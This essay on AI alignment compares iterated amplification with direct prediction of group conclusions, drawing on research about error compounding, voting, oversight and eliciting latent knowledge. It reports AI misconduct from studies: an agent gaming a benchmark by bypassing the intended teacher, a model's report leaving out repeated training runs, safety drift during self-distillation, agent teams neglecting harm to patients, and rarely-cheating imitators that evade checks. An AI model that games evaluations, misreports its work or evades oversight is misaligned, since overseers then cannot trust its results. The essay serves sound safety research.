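AI agents have since found still better methods, at least for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning existing techniques on a set of chat preferences, and the best technique recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised this to 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94 per cent on maths and 47 per cent on coding without further redesign.

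When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and think a richer way of scoring answers might do better. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the true answers and returned how much of the gap they had recovered, which no developer could do with an unanswered question.

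*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a student can surpass its teacher if pre-training (the general training that comes first) has already brought it near the right answer. The student improves for a while, then levels off at a point set by the errors in the teacher's labels. So imitated labels can be worth having even when they are flawed, but the sceptic still has to consider how large their errors are.

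### From cheap computations to expensive ones

Chantiel's second answer was to train on computations that need few resources, such as the deliberations of small groups, and hope that the skill carried over to those that need many. Researchers call this kind of transfer easy-to-hard generalisation.

The evidence has become less favourable as the tests have become finer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, note that Hase and colleagues had found in 2024 that training on easy questions was often about as good as training on hard ones, even for answering hard questions. That study relied partly on human judgements of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues instead used the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, and a formula from educational testing:

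P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. If the difficulty exceeds the ability by three, the chance is about 5 per cent. What models found hard had little to do with what people found hard.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training usually helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and with large gaps the models sometimes did worse than with no training. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and some levels contained little more than a hundred questions, so a frontier model with a large training set might generalise across larger gaps. But the trend is bad for a plan that trains on groups of ten to predict groups of a thousand.

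A model can learn to solve much harder problems by repeatedly training on its own answers to slightly harder ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a tiny transformer on two million sums of numbers up to 16 digits long. The model then answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer, trained on its own answers and moved on to the next length. By repeating this, it learned to add numbers up to 100 digits long with almost perfect accuracy, without being given any more correct answers.

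The numbers had their digits in reverse order, which makes addition easier because a model can carry as it goes. The same procedure failed on multiplication and on finding routes through mazes because errors built up from round to round. It worked when Lee and colleagues removed suspiciously short answers and kept only answers that several models agreed on. They also found that the difficulty had to rise in a controlled way.

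These results support the defender on iteration and the sceptic on amplification. The models worked up to hard problems over many rounds, but without human help and without copies of a model splitting a question between them. If deliberation behaved like addition, developers could train a predictor on small groups, use it to label examples for slightly larger groups, and repeat. Nobody has shown that it does, and a larger group may be less predictable than a longer sum because an eleventh official may know something that changes the question.

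Chantiel's version also requires a model to transfer what it learns from one kind of computation to another. It might practise on quick computer programs and then have to predict an argument among people. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares a change in difficulty with a change in form. After training on 802 easier planning problems, models improved on harder ones under every training method except plain imitation of worked examples. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the improvement was close to zero or negative. Specially designed two-stage training did produce substantial transfer, so transfer is possible, but it takes more than practice on whichever examples are easiest to produce.

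### Conclusions already in print

The third answer is to use existing documents, which need no new labels. People have published an enormous number of research papers, court judgments and public inquiry reports, many of which record what a group concluded after long work. Chantiel suggested training a model to imitate top researchers' papers and then letting it write new ones much faster.

For some tasks, few training examples exist. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* notes that collections of published book summaries typically cover only hundreds of well-known books, and gives one with 439 as an example. Long deliberations on questions that no individual could answer must be rarer still. An inquiry also usually settles its question only once, with one set of members and rules, so its record can't show what a larger group would have said.

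The record is also useful because models have already been trained on much of it. If a model has learned a great deal about rivers, budgets and public inquiries in pre-training, a few labels may be enough to elicit that knowledge. The 2018 comparison, in which models trained from scratch needed tens of millions of true answers, would then be a poor guide to what a direct predictor needs today. This is probably the sceptic's best answer, and it fits the theory that pre-training brings a student model close to the truth before its teacher provides any labels.

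Burns and colleagues warn that this may also make their own results look too good, since their students had probably seen similar questions in pre-training. They checked with image models pre-trained without labels, and these still recovered about 40 to 60 per cent of the gap. So students can outperform their teachers on tasks they have never seen answered. But the images contained the information a model needed to recognise the objects, whereas published text may not contain what a thousand people would work out together for the first time.

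Scarce labels work better for a model that has also learned from written reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with few examples, with unreliable rewards, or with rewards the models generated themselves. Models whose training scores rose slowly went on to do well on new problems, while those whose scores quickly reached their maximum had mostly memorised the examples. Prior training on written reasoning was necessary for success. Combined with extra pre-training on the subject, it enabled a three-billion-parameter model to succeed in all three settings, after failing in each without it. A sceptic of iterated amplification can use inquiry reports in this way, since they usually give the reasons for a verdict. The model would then learn from intermediate supervision as well as from group conclusions.

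Defenders of iterated amplification can use the published record too. Nobody today would start with a model that answers at random, and an M(0) pre-trained on that record would need fewer rounds and fewer labels in each. Pre-training reduces the further training that both methods need. It helps most with questions similar to those people have already answered, and for these the sceptic may well need no rounds of amplification.

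### Answers that a program can check

Some questions need neither method to supply a training signal. Christiano and colleagues point out that generating the signal is trivial when a program can judge success, as in a game of Go. The same is true of formal proofs. A model can propose thousands of proofs and learn from the ones a proof checker accepts.

The check has to measure the right thing. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to make a strong model learn maths from a weak teacher. The agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

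For many practical questions, the only way to check an answer is to wait. Christiano and colleagues consider training a model on the long-run outcomes of transit systems, and note that each data point would take ten years to arrive. The river town would have to wait for a flood as bad as the worst on record, and would then learn only whether the defence it had built was good enough.

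## One large approximation or many small ones

When nobody can check an answer, a mistake in one round can become a training label in the next. Chantiel argued that iterated amplification therefore loses reliability exponentially, because each distillation inherits earlier errors and adds new ones, while a single amplification step needs only one distillation. This is premise 5, that one large approximation adds less error than many small ones.

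### Ten rounds at 99 per cent

Suppose each round preserves 99 per cent of the previous round's right answers and never corrects a wrong one. After n rounds, 0.99ⁿ of the original right answers remain, which is 90.4 per cent after ten rounds and 50 per cent after 69. After ten rounds, 99 per cent would remain if each round preserved 99.9 per cent, and about 60 per cent would remain if each preserved 95 per cent.

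A direct predictor beats ten rounds of amplification, each 99 per cent accurate, only if it is right more than 90.4 per cent of the time. It must go from the question to the whole tree's conclusion in one step, which is probably much harder to learn than one round's work. Nobody has measured either figure on a realistic task. Burns and colleagues found that several small steps beat one large step on some tasks but not others, so the comparison could go either way.

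The sum depends heavily on the assumption that errors never cancel. Suppose instead that each round also corrects a fraction r of the wrong answers, perhaps because the official notices that two copies of the model contradict each other. The share of right answers then goes from a to

0.99a + r(1 − a),

and settles at r / (r + 0.01). If r is one half, it settles at 98 per cent, however many rounds follow.

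Some wrong subanswers also do no harm. The river town's official chose the storage basins because they would cost 20 million over fifty years, while the wall would cost 27 million. If a copy of the model had put the wall's upkeep at 250,000 a year instead of 300,000, the basins would still have seemed cheaper. If it had dropped a zero and put the upkeep at 30,000, the wall would have seemed to cost 13.5 million, and the official would have chosen the wall.

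Errors can also build up much faster than 1 per cent a round. Suppose the official always relies on four subanswers and any wrong one makes the answer wrong. If each round adds a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of a right answer is 0.99 after the first round, 0.99⁵ after the second and 0.99²¹ after the third. By the fifth it is 0.99³⁴¹, or about 3 per cent.

### The same problem inside one group

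A single amplification step doesn't avoid this, because a group's mistakes compound too. If each member of the tree of 1,111 people makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014,

or about once in 70,000 runs. A direct predictor that learned this group's conclusions perfectly would also learn any mistakes that reached the top.

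Repetition can fix this. Suppose five people independently attempt each piece of work and the majority answer is used. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 times. The chance that all 1,111 results are right rises to about 99 per cent, but this takes five times the work.

The same remedy works between rounds. If the official asks five separately trained models each of the four subquestions and accepts the majority answer, the error rate stays close to the 1 per cent that the latest round adds. So reliability doesn't have to fall exponentially with repeated distillation, as long as the five models make their mistakes independently.

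These calculations also assume that mistakes at different points in the tree are unrelated. If 1 per cent of questions confused every member and the rest confused nobody, the group would be right 99 per cent of the time without any voting. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that work out value-added tax, likewise says that the accuracy of a chain of steps can be higher than the product of the steps' accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower when errors are scattered or arise as one agent hands work to the next.

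Mistakes spread when nobody notices them. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far faults spread through chains of AI agents. As the chains grew from three steps to seven, the average spread of hidden errors in content rose from 0.93 to 4.67, while faults in the agents' tools didn't spread at all. So a copy of the model that returned gibberish about the wall's upkeep would do less damage than one that returned a believable but wrong figure.

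### Reliability amplification

Christiano had recognised this problem by 2016, five years before Chantiel raised it. He proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*, which aims to turn a model that usually works into one that fails much less often. He thought iterated amplification by imitation would need something like it, and that cascading failures could otherwise be fatal to the approach.

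For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three copies of the model, each of which has a small probability ε of failing.
2. Let them discuss the question and each propose an answer.
3. Let each copy vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose ε is 1 per cent. Two or more copies fail together with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03 per cent, in which case we can't expect the procedure to work. Exactly one copy fails with probability 2.94 per cent. If the procedure then picked one of the three proposals at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be 1 per cent. The procedure therefore improves on a single copy only if the two working copies recognise good answers better than chance. If it chose the bad proposal only one time in ten, the overall failure rate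 would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

This works only if each copy is usually right on every question, so that failures are a matter of luck. If a model gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, voting makes things worse, because a majority of five independent tries is wrong 68 per cent of the time. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, *security amplification*, where the goal is to make them harder to find.

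The working copies also have to be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random and can't judge the others' choices, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. Longer tasks make agreement harder. Three copies might each propose the first step of a different flood plan, and the vote would commit the town to a plan that only one of them understood. If that copy later failed, the others couldn't take over, so the copies need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. A faulty copy also must not be much cleverer than the others, or it could persuade them to accept its answer.

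Discussion and voting also leave each copy less time for the question itself. Suppose that amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating them in the right proportions produces a net gain if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, suppose amplification adds 10 points of capability but makes failures ten times as common, while reliability amplification removes 2 points and makes failures ten times rarer. Applying each once leaves the model 8 points more capable and just as reliable. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that real procedures would satisfy this condition.

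### A million steps without a mistake

Voting has since worked on a very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate call to a language model and made no mistakes.

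For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99.9 per cent and a required lead k of 3, a wrong move wins about once in a billion votes. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes in the full puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs slightly more voting at each step.

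Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. The system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs of the kind of confusion that made several attempts at the same step fail. In a test on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never got the same step wrong. But one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

This is strong evidence that decomposition need not become less reliable as a task grows. But the researchers gave the model the strategy in advance, and each step had a single right answer, so the system could compare answers exactly. An official deciding on a flood defence also has to work out which subquestions to ask. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early tests in which agents divided up large multiplication problems themselves.

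MAKER also ran every step when it solved the puzzle, so it supports the amplification step but doesn't test whether a new model could learn to give the result directly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory that fits MAKER's kind of voting but doesn't cover open debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### When the copies make the same mistake

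Five copies of a model may all have learned the same wrong fact, which voting can't correct. The table uses the earlier tree of 1,111 members, with five tries at each point and a 1 per cent error rate for each try. It varies the share of those errors that all five tries make together.

| Share of errors common to all five tries | Chance that every point in the tree is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
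| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| All | 0.0014% |

Even fairly rare shared mistakes can therefore undo most of the benefit of voting. Real models share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so the models were in effect predicting a majority verdict. Kohli estimates how many independent votes k models are worth with the formula

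k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as its best member. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

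Choosing models from different developers might seem an obvious solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does find more overlap between models from the same developer, but it also finds more between models that are individually accurate, so the problem could get worse as models improve. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

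p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err 1 per cent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong once in 10,000 times. If the correlation is 0.3, both are wrong about 31 times in 10,000. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they used a second method to read the activity, the rate of shared error rose slightly.

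Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote cannot produce a right answer that none of the voters gave. On a set of hard mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's study failed on the same 5.2 per cent, more than twice the share expected from their pairwise correlations. That figure is rough because it rests on only 17 problems.

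Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake.

### Vague imitations and a common end point

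One commenter replied to Chantiel that real imitations of people would be vague and work only in familiar situations, and saw schemes like iterated amplification mostly as ways to make up for such flaws. Chantiel accepted that amplification could be valuable if the imitations were especially limited. The reply matters for premise 5 because an imitator that is right 99 per cent of the time on familiar questions may be much less reliable on new ones. A single large amplification step would put copies of this imitator throughout the tree, including many places where the work is unfamiliar.

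Repeated rounds can make up for a poor start if the people or models in each round correct some of the mistakes they inherit. One large step has no later rounds in which to do this. In the earlier calculation, where each round fixes half of the wrong answers, models that start with 60 per cent and 0 per cent of answers right both reach about 98 per cent after ten rounds. This is a simple case of the second reply, that repeated amplification may pull different starting models towards the same end point.

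But the common end point has to be a good one. In chess, developers can play each new model against the last and keep the one that wins more games, so they would notice if the process were settling on bad play. The only standard in the river town is what the official accepts. If the official always compares building prices and ignores upkeep, the rounds may converge very reliably on the wall. The commenter suggested that longer reflection and discussion with others might serve as a standard, as winning does in chess, provided that models didn't learn to exploit flaws in the process.

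*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's scheme, gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. It compares the rounds to a random walk in which imperfect local standards guide each step, and argues that there is no reason to expect a good outcome. In one of its examples, the human stops the other copies as soon as one produces an appealing plan. Distillation then favours models that find appealing plans quickly, and after a few rounds the models may be very good at appealing to the human but no better at planning. This is a serious objection to the claim that iteration corrects its own errors, but a direct predictor trained on the same person's approval would also learn what appeals to that person.

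### Training on a model's own output

A model that learns repeatedly from its own answers can improve at first and then get worse. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, prove this for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then retrains on its own predictions. Each round removes some of the original noise but also loses some of the real pattern. In one case covered by their formulas, a round preserves 99 per cent of the pattern and halves the noise left over from the first fit. After ten rounds, only about a thousandth of that noise remains, but each further round still loses some of the pattern. The total error can therefore fall and then rise, in which case there is a best round at which to stop.

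*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that when models train on their own output, performance on rare cases deteriorates early, sometimes after only a few rounds. This would be a particular problem for the river town, whose decision depends on a flood that almost never happens. The review also finds that adding a model's own output to other training data can be safe if that output's share in each round stays below a limit that depends on the task.

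Agreement between models can limit such losses. In their multiplication experiments, Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. The models averaged 31 per cent accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, but 93.3 per cent of the kept answers were right. The models often repeated mistakes that had entered their training data, but after 20 rounds of training on addition they could still learn longer sums despite a surprising number of wrong labels.

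Agreement may become less useful as the rounds continue. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that the benefit of majority voting shrinks as a model improves through self-training. Tests of skill can also miss changes in safety. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that initially safe models could drift towards unsafe answers over rounds of training on their own output while their mathematical skill held up.

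Iterated amplification has a person help produce new answers in every round, but none of these experiments did. So they are a better guide to what would happen if a model took over the person's part, as Christiano and colleagues propose for most training questions. The experimental results give developers a reason to keep some new human work in every round, even though this makes labels more expensive.

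### Mistakes that training never reaches

Even if the rounds usually correct mistakes, they can do so only on questions that come up in training. In the tree of 1,111 people, 1,000 are at the bottom. Suppose one of their answers is wrong and would change the final verdict. Checking 100 random paths down the tree would give only about a 10 per cent chance of finding the error. If that subquestion never comes up in training, the model may keep giving the wrong answer in every round.

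Debate, a related training method, gives models a reason to look for such errors. Two models defend different answers before a human judge, and each earns a reward for winning. A debater that knows where the other side's argument goes wrong can choose which subquestion to examine next, so it can reach any answer at the bottom of this tree in three choices, one for each level below the top. Christiano saw this as debate's main advantage over amplification.

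Debate works only if a debater can find the error and the judge can recognise it when the debate reaches it. Debate also needs a chain of subanswers to examine. Iterated amplification can supply one if the official and the copies of the model work through the question again. A direct predictor returns only the verdict, so the debaters would have to construct the argument themselves.

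## Whether a predicted conclusion can be trusted

Anyone who acts on a verdict without an argument is taking it on trust. Premise 6 is that a direct predictor deserves as much trust as a model trained in rounds. Besides making accidental errors, a model can learn to do something its developers never intended, while its answers look good enough that nobody notices.

### An overseer that keeps pace

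Defenders of amplification reply that their method always has somebody qualified to check the model. In every round, the new model's teacher is the official with copies of the previous model. Distillation usually loses some of the teacher's ability, so the teacher should be slightly ahead of the student, and it can get further ahead by taking more time or consulting more copies. Suppose M(10) recommended the wall because its training data included flattering reports about walls that a construction firm had spread across the internet. An official working alone would probably never find out, but one with several copies of M(9) might, although M(9) may have learned from the same reports.

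Amplification is supposed to build trust round by round. An unaided person checks M(1), M(1) helps to check M(2), and so on. A direct predictor has to reach the level of M(10) in one step, with nothing at the level of M(9) to check it. The group itself could check the predictor, but developers want the predictor for questions on which it is impractical to convene the group. An official could ask four copies of the predictor for help, but nobody has checked those copies, and they would all share any fault.

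That chain works only if its first step is sound. The untrained M(0) of the 2018 experiments couldn't have deceived anyone, but developers today would start with a pre-trained model that may already know more about flood defences than the official does. In plain distillation, nobody also checks how the student arrived at its answers, so the teacher's ability to investigate goes unused. A strong overseer therefore protects the town only if developers also have some way to look inside the student.

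### What imitation guarantees

In 2018, Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on how imitation could keep a powerful system safe. Their exchange appears in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, from Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Exact imitation was the part of the scheme that interested Yudkowsky most. An exact imitation of a decent person is as decent as that person, whereas a model that learns to win a person's approval may do so in ways the person would be horrified to discover.

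His example is a program that solves the Rubik's Cube. Developers can confirm that it works by running it on many cubes, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Developers can easily test whether an answer does what they wanted, but it is very hard to test that it does nothing else. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem because its answers have only the properties that the person's own answers would have.

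An inexact imitation of a person may still be unsafe. Yudkowsky would expect an imitation that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent to be fairly safe. But if the only guarantee is that people can't tell the imitation from a human, its answers could contain harmful additions that people can't detect.

For the river town, how far a predicted verdict can be trusted depends heavily on its form. A choice between "the wall" and "the basins" could be wrong, but it has no room for extra content, while a 200-page engineering design has plenty. Chantiel wanted a predictor that could do the work of top researchers, whose conclusions are much more like the design.

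Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose moves a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. A person is more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a system that could imitate people exactly would already be more capable than they are, and developers would have to trust it before the first round of amplification began.

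A direct predictor avoids some of this, because it doesn't have to reproduce anybody's phrasing or habits. But the harder the group's question is, the more predicting their conclusion is like answering the question. To predict what a thousand researchers would discover, a model would need most of the ability to discover it.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the problem, but thought it implausible and wasn't relying on it. He planned to start with agents too weak to do harmful planning of their own, combine them in a way that adds ability but not such planning, and repeat. The imitations could then make many mistakes, as long as being less capable didn't make them less well-meaning.

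Christiano also hoped for *informed oversight*, in which a more capable overseer understands a weaker model's reasoning well enough to notice when an answer has a harmful side effect. One way to do this is to train a second model that shares the weaker model's parameters and explains that model's answers. Developers would also search for situations where the model was especially likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard, and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

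A sceptic could attach an explaining model to a direct predictor too. Somebody would still have to judge the explanations, and the rounds of amplification are meant to supply a capable enough judge. This is the best argument against premise 6, but it depends on a technique that Christiano hadn't yet worked out.

### Catching a predictor that rarely cheats

Yudkowsky estimated how much checking a dishonest imitator would require. Suppose a vast tree of imitated people exchanges a quadrillion messages, and that at a billion points a bad message could do damage. A dishonest predictor gives the bad message a one-in-a-million chance at each of those points, so about a thousand bad messages get into every run. But whenever developers compare its predictions with what a real person does, it looks 0.999999 times as good as an honest predictor. After a million comparisons, the odds that it is honest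 have fallen only by a factor of

(1 / 0.999999)^1,000,000 ≈ e ≈ 2.7.

Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of someone's work. Christiano replied that a better method could probably do it with a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

A direct predictor gives only one output per question, so the same cheating rate would produce one bad verdict in a million questions. This is an advantage over running the whole tree, though M(10) has it too once training is over. The disadvantage is that each comparison now requires a real group's verdict. With the tree of 1,111 people working an hour each, seven million comparisons would take 7.8 billion person-hours.

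Random checks also protect poorly against rare but serious failures. If the town convenes a real assembly on one question in a hundred, chosen at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of checking a verdict that would ruin it.

### Decent members of a harmful group

Even a perfectly honest predictor's answers are only as good as the conclusions of the group it predicts. Yudkowsky's point about members who follow written rules without understanding them applies to their morals as well as their knowledge, because members can't prevent harm that none of them can see, however good their intentions.

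Christiano agreed that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. He thought a system goes wrong because something in it is searching for harmful results, so the task is to combine people without creating such a search. Whether that is possible depends on how far people can split difficult thinking into pieces they still understand.

Recent experiments with AI teams suggest that splitting up work can cause problems even when nothing in the system is searching for harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals and worse at following ethical guidelines. In the transcripts, agents reasoned about their own part of the work and lost sight of constraints on the whole.

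Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

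In one condition, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the single agent's program caught 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's ability didn't predict how badly its teams would behave.

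Srinivasan and colleagues then recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which could have been chance. Agents in teams often left problems alone because fixing them was outside their part of the job. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained much less of the difference.

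Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to make the teams' programs safer. Reviewers who checked each coder's piece didn't reliably help, even when told to think about safety. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. All the models were Anthropic's, and the tasks forced a trade-off that many real tasks don't. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the overseer argument, because an official who checks each subanswer separately may approve all four and miss what is wrong with the plan.

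The same results are bad for both methods. Iterated amplification splits questions by design, and nothing in the subquestion would lead the copy of M(1) that estimates the cost of the storage basins to consider who camps below them. The official could reserve one subquestion in every session for possible harms, so that the next model would learn from answers that took them into account. A direct predictor would need a group that also set aside time for possible harms, since it would learn a careless group's conclusions just as readily. On this evidence, a developer who wants a trustworthy answer might do better to give one capable model the whole question and let it reason at length.

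### What a reader can check

If a predictor returns only "the basins", the town has almost nothing to check, and somebody has to repeat the deliberation to find out whether the verdict is right. The official's session in the second round left much more to check, including the decisive upkeep figures, which anyone with the folder of quotations could look up.

Distillation discards this record too, so M(2) also returns only "the basins". But if the developers keep the earlier models, they can rebuild the part of the record they need. The official puts the subquestions behind M(10)'s answer to four copies of M(9) and picks the most doubtful reply. The official then puts the subquestions behind that reply to copies of M(8), and continues down to M(1), whose answers one person can check in 15 minutes. The nine sessions take two and a quarter hours and produce 36 subanswers from a tree of 349,525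 officials.

The developers of a direct predictor could do the same only if they also trained it on small questions and it learned to answer them well. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a further difficulty in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. She said that debate between models can bring out knowledge that breaks down into explicit steps, but that it works badly for rules of thumb that a model learned because they fit its training data. A judge can't check such a rule without going through the data. Much of what a direct predictor learns about how groups reach their verdicts would probably consist of such rules.

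The rebuilt tree shows how an official with good assistants would reach the answer, but M(10) may have reached it differently. If the tree's answer is the wall and M(10)'s is the basins, the official has a useful warning. If both answers are the basins, M(10) could still have used a shortcut that will fail on the next question.

A model that writes out its reasoning raises the same doubt, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. On problems like the long lists of rotations that He and colleagues tested, the model clearly uses the written steps to reach its answer. Srinivasan and colleagues' results are also encouraging. Another model identified three behaviours in the agents' transcripts that accounted for most of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. That model had seen each run's final score, which could have influenced its reading, but it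 had to support every finding with a quotation.

A useful record can still leave out what matters most. In Owen and Bye's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted the repeated training runs. A town that asks a predictor to justify its verdict afterwards might get an equally selective account.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of text. If that is right, the reasoning a model writes is a prediction of what some reasoner would write. Even when that reasoning is complete, its trustworthiness depends on the reasoner being predicted, so readers have to know what kind of reasoner that is before relying on it.

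### Right about the people, wrong about the river

A model can correctly predict what a group would conclude even when that conclusion is wrong. Suppose the ground survey for the storage basins came from the wrong valley. A model could infer this from a pattern in the readings, but no resident would notice. The assembly would choose the basins, so a perfect predictor of its decision would answer "the basins", even though they would leak.

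Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine a general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the camera shows nothing wrong, even though the AI's calculation of what it would show included the swap. The developers want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

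People can train the reporter only on cases in which they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the model has inferred about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters.

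Human mistakes in the training data lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 videos and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 980 labels, while a perfect human simulator repeats the 20 mistakes and matches all 1,000.

A direct predictor of a group is a human simulator, which Christiano and colleagues worry that training might produce by accident. The sceptic of amplification is asking for one deliberately. This is a serious problem for premise 6 if the town treats a prediction of what people would conclude as a statement of what is true.

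Amplification reduces the problem by improving people's judgment. An official with good assistants might think to ask whether the survey came from the right valley. But a perfect predictor of the same assisted officials would also give the corrected verdict, because both methods are limited by what those officials would conclude. Christiano, who invented amplification, and his co-authors conclude that neither amplification nor debate would solve the problem, even if every other difficulty with them disappeared. They argue that training can find patterns with less effort than people need to understand them. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one only to predict the shape. Assistants trained to explain would then lag behind the model they were supposed to help people understand.

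Simple fixes have failed in theory. A reporter that simulates a human gives the same answer about two situations that look identical on camera, so developers might reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a counterexample in which the reporter varies its answers without becoming more honest, because it uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

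### Asking for people and getting an AI

Hubinger and colleagues explain how a predictor might stop predicting people. They consider a developer who asks a model to predict research published a year from now, such as a complete method for making AI safe. To do this, the model has to predict who would most likely have written it.

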